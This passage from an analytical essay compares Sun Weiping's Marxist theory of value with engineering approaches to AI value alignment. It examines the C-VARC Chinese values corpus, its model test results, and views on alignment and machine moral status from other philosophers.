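The claim about creativity has held up least well. AlphaGo played moves against Lee that startled professionals and that nobody had written into it. Yuan could answer that the training method came from people, but people also learn by methods they did not choose. The claim about purpose depends on what counts as a purpose. A program can keep a goal fixed while it changes its plans, though Yuan would say the goal is still somebody else's. Self-awareness is the hardest of the three to test from outside, as Searle's example implies.

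Yuan's argument from needs is better. He says that an animal at least has to eat and drink, while AI needs nothing for itself. If that is true, nothing is good or bad for a robot, and on Sun's theory it cannot be a value subject however well it plays. A robot could have formal obligations without any needs, the reverse of the deer, which has needs but no obligations. A theory that combines needs, judgment and responsibility in one "subject" is easy to apply to healthy adults, who have all three.

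Another Marxist objection concerns the word "labour", which the title of Sun's lecture puts in quotation marks. In *人工智能的马克思劳动价值论审思* (AI in the Light of Marx's Labour Theory of Value), Wang (2021) argues that what AI does is not equivalent to human labour, because only human labour creates economic value. He warns that admitting AI could completely replace human labour would mean denying the labour theory and, with it, the foundations of classical Marxism. This explains why a Marxist would want complete replacement to be impossible, but it is not evidence about what machines can do.

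### A second subject

If a machine one day had needs and purposes of its own, much of Sun's theory could still apply. Value would remain relative to a subject, but there would be more subjects. A power cut that is a nuisance to a household might be a disaster for the machine. The theory already allows the same thing to differ in value between subjects, as when peanuts nourish one child and endanger another.

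Sun's reliance on humanity as a whole causes trouble here, because the survival of the human species and who speaks for humanity would mean little to a machine. Li Deshun's remark that values converge as far as subjects do helps little, since a machine that doesn't breathe has no stake of its own in clean air. And because Sun has ruled out truths of value that bind every subject, he could not tell either people or the machine that they were mistaken to disregard the other. He demands the status of value subject for "all people", but he cannot settle from his definition of value whether that status should extend beyond people.

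Zhao Bin and Tian Tianzeng (2024), in *共生视域下的智能机器道德地位* (The Moral Status of Intelligent Machines in the Symbiotic Perspective), would grant machines moral status on other grounds. Borrowing the idea of symbiosis from biology, they argue that intelligent machines have intrinsic value because they help maintain a network that benefits both machines and people. This fits Sun's picture of joint evolution. But it comes close to valuing a being for its contribution to others, and by that standard the unemployed worker would again have little value.

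Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue (2026), in *逆向价值对齐困境下人工智能治理范式重构* (Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm Facing the Dilemma of Reverse Value Alignment), go furthest by proposing a structure with two subjects, "human-AI". They fear that people who rely on AI will gradually come to think like it, for instance by phrasing their questions to suit a program. Like the master in Hegel's story of master and slave, people would still be called masters but lose their independence. Sun Weiping's "vassals" are in much the same position, although their paper does not cite him.

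Their proposal is more cautious than its name suggests. They call present-day AI a "quasi-subject" and treat it as equal to people only at the level of ideas. They would give it a place in the chain of social responsibility, where it could face supervision and even sanctions. They also favour giving AI robot bodies, so that it learns about human values from more than text. They would build limits on lifetime, abilities, resources and social influence into every system. For example, they suggest a decay function, which reduces a system's capacities or its weight in decisions over time. If the weight halved every year, it would fall to an eighth of its original value after three years.

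Such limits are a sensible precaution for a tool, but they need a justification for a subject, because people do not normally set a date after which an equal no longer counts. The idea of alienation would change as well. An object that people have made can become an alien force, but if the object is a subject, its power over them is ordinary domination, like that of one person over another. It might also have a complaint of its own. If a robot had purposes but worked all day for an owner who ignored them and kept what it made, it would be in the position of Marx's weaver.

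## How the approach differs from engineering-centred AI ethics

Sun wants to "embed" justice in algorithms, and many engineers already work on similar tasks. Engineering-centred AI ethics turns ethical aims into specifications, training methods, measurements and tests for AI systems. According to a report from Fudan University, AI ethics as a whole is moving towards law, institutions and engineering. The report distinguishes "technology-directed" AI ethics from a "humanities-directed" kind, which covers interpretation, cultural criticism and relations between people and machines. Sun's work clearly belongs to the humanities-directed kind.

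The engineers' main method is value alignment, the effort to make an AI system's behaviour fit human values or intentions. Most of this work now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Sun's 2024 abstract does not mention this method, so it gives no basis for attributing a view on alignment to him.

### From twelve values to 257,609 rules

*C-VARC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a large Chinese alignment project that was released in June 2025 as the Chinese Values Corpus and has since been revised and renamed. The project starts from the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes prosperity and harmony for the nation, equality and the rule of law for society, and integrity and friendship for the individual. The researchers used earlier literature and a panel of experts to divide the twelve into 50 narrower values.

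A word like "friendship" gives a language model little guidance, so the team collected rules of thumb. Each rule must include an action and a moral judgment of it, and must make sense without the story that prompted it. For a story about telling a husband not to buy his dream boat, "It is unfriendly to crush someone's dreams" qualifies as a rule. "Boats are expensive" does not, because it contains no judgment of anyone's conduct.

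About 27 percent of the initial rules came from two English-language collections, after the language model Qwen2.5-72B discarded rules that did not fit the framework. The same model wrote the rest from Chinese material, mostly web pages but also the *People's Daily* and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. For instance, it used a report of tomb robbers in a cornfield to write the rule that raiding ancient tombs is immoral.

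Forty people with backgrounds in AI or philosophy then reviewed 36,000 of the rules, with two people reviewing each rule. They threw out 1,980 as unrelated to the values and found only 204 in conflict with the framework. The pairs agreed far more often than they would by chance. But the average reviewer spent about three hours on 1,800 rules, or about six seconds on each. That may be long enough to see whether a rule fits a list of values, but it is hardly long enough to consider whether the rule is right, which reviewers were not asked to do. One worked example in the instructions is a rule in favour of proposing ideas about paying surrogate mothers. The reviewer is to mark it as a violation and replace it with a statement that surrogacy is illegal and seriously unethical. Qwen2.5-72B reviewed the remaining rules, using the human decisions as examples.

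### What the numbers show

The team wrote 170 scenarios on six sensitive themes to test whether people and models recognise these values. Each scenario offered one response based on a rule from the corpus, one based on a contrasting rule from the English-language collections, and one distractor. Seven language models from 2024 and early 2025 and five Chinese volunteers chose among the responses. The volunteers had not helped build the corpus and did not know where the responses came from.

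| Theme | Scenarios | Models choosing the corpus's option (average) | People choosing it (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogacy | 35 | 72.0% | 96.4% |
| Prejudice | 5 | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| Politics | 50 | 57.1% | 86.0% |
| Firearms | 35 | 86.1% | 98.2% |
| Drugs | 15 | 99.6% | 100% |
| Suicide | 30 | 95.7% | 96.8% |

Some of these figures are weak evidence about Chinese values in particular. On drugs, the alternative to "Do not sell drugs" was "It's fine to sell drugs", and nearly anyone anywhere would choose the first. Politics is the largest theme and the most revealing. Its scenarios set rules such as "Pursuing communism is worthy of respect" against rules such as "You should not be a communist". DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, chose the corpus's rule 80 percent of the time, while the American model Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it 29 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues treat politics separately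 and report averages of at least 72 percent for the other five themes. The five people also differed over politics, with individual rates from 68 to 96 percent.

The team also searched the corpus for rules that clash. A program picked out pairs on related subjects that seemed to contradict each other, and Qwen2.5-72B wrote five dilemmas for each of the 80,901 pairs. One dilemma sets a child's wishes against parental authority. Most of the models whose choices Wu and colleagues describe favoured the child, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-3.5-Turbo favoured the parents. Some pairs don't actually conflict, such as "Respect everyone" and "You should respect dogs", which the program gave a contradiction score of 0.99 out of 1.

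The team put 10,998 dilemmas to 17 models, and at least one model disagreed with the others on 65.4 percent of them. If each model independently departed from the usual answer just 6 percent of the time, about 65 percent of dilemmas (1 − 0.94¹⁷) would have a dissenter. The figure therefore shows that the models differ, but not that they differ deeply.

The corpus is also meant for training. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote 5,000 questions that users might ask, working in one version from only the name of a value and in the other from the name and a concrete rule. It then answered each question without seeing the value or the rule, and two small models were trained on the questions and answers. On a Chinese test of moral judgment, Qwen3-8B scored 81.5 percent before training, 83.1 after training from value names and 86.1 after training from rules. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.9, 53.1 and 66.0.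 Llama's headline gain of almost 13 points is the difference between the two kinds of training, and it mostly reflects the drop after training from value names. Training from rules raised Llama's score only about 3 points above its score before training.

In an additional experiment with Qwen3-8B, the trained model did no better when DeepSeek was given the rule while writing its answers, scoring 84.6 percent against 84.9. The rules seem to help by producing more varied and specific questions. The moral content of the answers comes largely from what DeepSeek had already learned.

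### Four points of comparison

The four contrasts below are inferences from Sun's theory of value, and he does not draw them himself. He does openly reject the beliefs that algorithms are value-neutral and that some values hold regardless of subject, time and place.

The difference in opening questions is clearest in the case of the corpus. Sun begins by asking for whom something is good or bad, while Wu and colleagues begin with a finished list and ask what acting on it would look like. Not all engineers start from such a list. Microsoft's Value Compass project has three research questions: which values AI systems have, which they should adopt, and how to align them with human values that vary between cultures and change over time. Yi (2025) opens *Value Compass Leaderboard*, a talk on the project's testing platform, by asking what researchers are actually aligning a model with. Sun could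 have asked the same question, though he would probably object to the idea that an AI system "has" values. On his theory, a system without needs or purposes has at most a pattern of choices that resembles a person's values.

Sun holds that values come from practice, which changes over time. The corpus draws on an official list, expert advice and a great deal of text. The text records what people do, but the model extracts praise and blame from it, which Sun would call evaluation, not value. If enough web pages praised a harmful folk remedy, a rule in its favour could enter the corpus, and a reviewer with six seconds to check the rule might approve it.

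Wu and colleagues warn against treating their framework as universal or as a complete account of what people in China value. In this respect they are closer to Sun than some advocates of universal values are. Gan and Peng (2026), in *The goal of AI value alignment*, want to align AI with "natural justice" and choose consensus values of all humanity that transcend users and communities. Sun could accept such a consensus where human needs overlap, but not as a truth above every subject.

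These engineering projects do take some account of the subject. Cultural differences are part of the problem Value Compass addresses. The five volunteers in the corpus study chose what they themselves thought best. In *Analysis on Measurement of Value Sensitivity with Artificial Intelligence Among Public*, Zhang Xueyi, Zhou Zhou and Zheng Yuhan surveyed people about which values designers should attend to. Transparency came first, followed by fair algorithms, protection of jobs and clear responsibility. Age and education affected the answers, while gender and occupation did not.

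A narrower criticism of the corpus does hold, because a value subject in Sun's sense makes decisions and the people in this project decide very little. The volunteer who rejected the corpus's option in about a third of the political scenarios lowered an average but did not change any rule. The reviewers could rewrite a rule that conflicted with the framework, but they could not revise the framework when a rule gave them reason to. Sun's demand that all people have the status of value subjects would require a way to do this, which the engineers' procedure lacks and Sun does not describe.

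The two approaches also define success differently. For Wu and colleagues, it is a higher score on a test, which can be checked in an afternoon. Sun wants a just social order and the free development of everyone, and the Marxism Research Network reports him arguing that people must turn the basic contradictions of the intelligent era into a force for social development. A bank's chatbot could gain five points on a morality test while the bank kept refusing the same loan applicants. However, Sun does not indicate how one could tell whether his own approach was working or failing.

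The two approaches still overlap in several places. The corpus is one way to embed values, though Sun would choose them differently. Yi's platform is "self-evolving", which resembles the "dynamic" evaluation Sun asks for. Microsoft describes its ultimate goal as a future in which humans and AI coexist, collaborate and "co-evolve", which is almost the same phrase as Sun's "joint evolution" and just as hard to interpret.

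### What is a developer supposed to do with a theory of value?

The strongest objection engineers can make to Sun's approach is that it gives them too little guidance on what to change in a system, an objection that applies to most general theories of value. A developer with a deadline to improve a chatbot that gives family advice could agree that value arises in practice between a historical subject and an object, and still not know what to change. The rule about crushing someone's dreams, whatever its faults, would at least let her write a test question quickly. Xu Meng's warning against treating technical defects as moral failings adds to the objection, because a chatbot that misreads a question needs repair before anyone debates its ethics.

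The best reply is that she cannot write the test question without deciding which answer is correct. In the political scenarios, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 29 percent and DeepSeek-V3 scored 80 percent. If the anti-communist rules had been the answer key, Claude would probably have scored much higher than DeepSeek, even though both models' answers would have been the same. Testing more scenarios or more models would not show which key to use. The lender's cut-off score depended on the same kind of choice.

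This reply shows that a choice of values comes first, but not that Sun's theory determines that choice. Engineers can fairly point out that Wu and colleagues stated their choice, so the criticism would apply better to work that leaves its choice unstated.

The developer could still use the theory to decide what to measure, although Sun does not propose this. For each rule, she could list the groups of people whose lives it affects and ask each group separately. Surrogate mothers, infertile couples and adults born through surrogacy might judge the corpus's rule very differently, and an average over five volunteers would hide those differences. She could also check what happens to people who follow the chatbot's advice, since people can be wrong about what is good for them. Both checks take more work than a multiple-choice test, and she would still have to decide what to do when the groups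 disagree.

### Other philosophers on alignment

In *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战* (The Philosophical Challenge of the "Human–Machine Alignment Problem" to DeepSeek), Xu Yingjin (2025) argues that alignment cannot be only an engineering problem because the users of one system want incompatible things. He compares the available solutions to two Chinese dynasties. The Zhou kings left their regions to local lords, and DeepSeek likewise lets users download its models and retrain them to suit themselves, which also lets them remove the safeguards. OpenAI controls ChatGPT centrally, as the Qin emperor ruled China, so everybody gets the same simple set of values.

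Local control may not produce local values either. Xu Yingjin, posing as an unmarried woman with a good income, her own home and a love of dogs and music, asked DeepSeek whether to marry soon, as her parents wished. The reply was to put her own view of her life first. Xu found this typically Western and liberal because it omitted the duty to raise a next generation, and he blamed the Chinese web pages used to train the model. One conversation is weak evidence, but it fits the corpus study, in which models' answers mostly favoured the child over the parents.

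Xu Yingjin's own solution is to distinguish harmless "fore-judgement" from prejudice. Everyone needs rough expectations about strangers, and an expectation becomes a prejudice when somebody clings to it despite striking evidence. A system may expect couriers to be in a hurry, but if a photograph shows one politely handing over a parcel, it should describe that. Xu thinks language models cannot learn to do this, because engineers train them by reward and punishment, much as psychologists once trained pigeons. He recommends a different design, with separate parts for memory, prediction and reasoning. Some of his evidence is now out of date, such as a limit of about 4,000 characters on what ChatGPT could take in at once.

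His definition is attractive because it needs no list of forbidden opinions. It works for beliefs that a photograph can correct, but not for the dispute about marriage. The woman and her parents might agree on every fact about her life and still disagree about what she owes them, so neither side would be clinging to a refuted expectation. This is another instance of the fact–value problem, which a better memory will not solve.

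Xia (2025), in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, wants to replace alignment with "value symbiosis". He objects that no single set of human values exists to align with, that values change, and that alignment may entrench whichever values already dominate. He also makes the technical argument that a corpus of written rules would miss much of what people know about behaving well, because it is skill that nobody has written down, such as how far to stand from a stranger in a lift or how a nurse adjusts her grip when a patient winces. The nurse is the better example, because someone can describe a careful touch without being able to perform it. The lift is a weak example, since people do write about such things and chatbots can give sensible advice on them.

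Xia's remedy is to build machines with vulnerable bodies. A machine that can break down and must maintain itself has to distinguish what is good for it from what is bad, so it can form its own values. In Sun's terms, Xia would make machines into value subjects by giving them needs. Xia recognises that their values may be hostile to ours and offers two principles to contain this danger. Under mutual benefit, people and machines would occupy different niches and depend on each other's skills. He suggests that machines could live in the deserts and carry bricks, while people live on the sunny plains and write poetry. Under mutual recognition, each would acknowledge that the other matters in its own right and not only as a tool.

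The division of labour already looks doubtful, because machines write poetry too. Recognition is more promising, and it supplies a relation between subjects who do not share needs, which Sun's theory lacks. But Xia gives no reason why a machine that did not care about people should start to recognise them, so he faces the same difficulty as Sun does with the factory owner. Xia also admits that his solution may bring new risks, including the decline of human abilities. He does not claim that symbiosis should replace alignment for today's systems, which have no values of their own to recognise.

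*An Analysis of Meta-value Norms in Artificial Intelligence Value Alignment* answers him directly. It argues that values that emerge from the bottom up cannot replace top-down design, and proposes one overriding norm, which is to live with machines in ways that everyone could adopt. Any more specific goal would be incomplete and open to revision, but anyone who wants to revise it must give the fullest reasons possible. This resembles the provisional rules that Sun's "dynamic" supervision seems to call for. Under such a norm, an infertile couple who objected to the corpus's rule on surrogacy could give their reasons and expect an answer, rather than only lower an average, provided that somebody had the job of listening and the power to change the rule.
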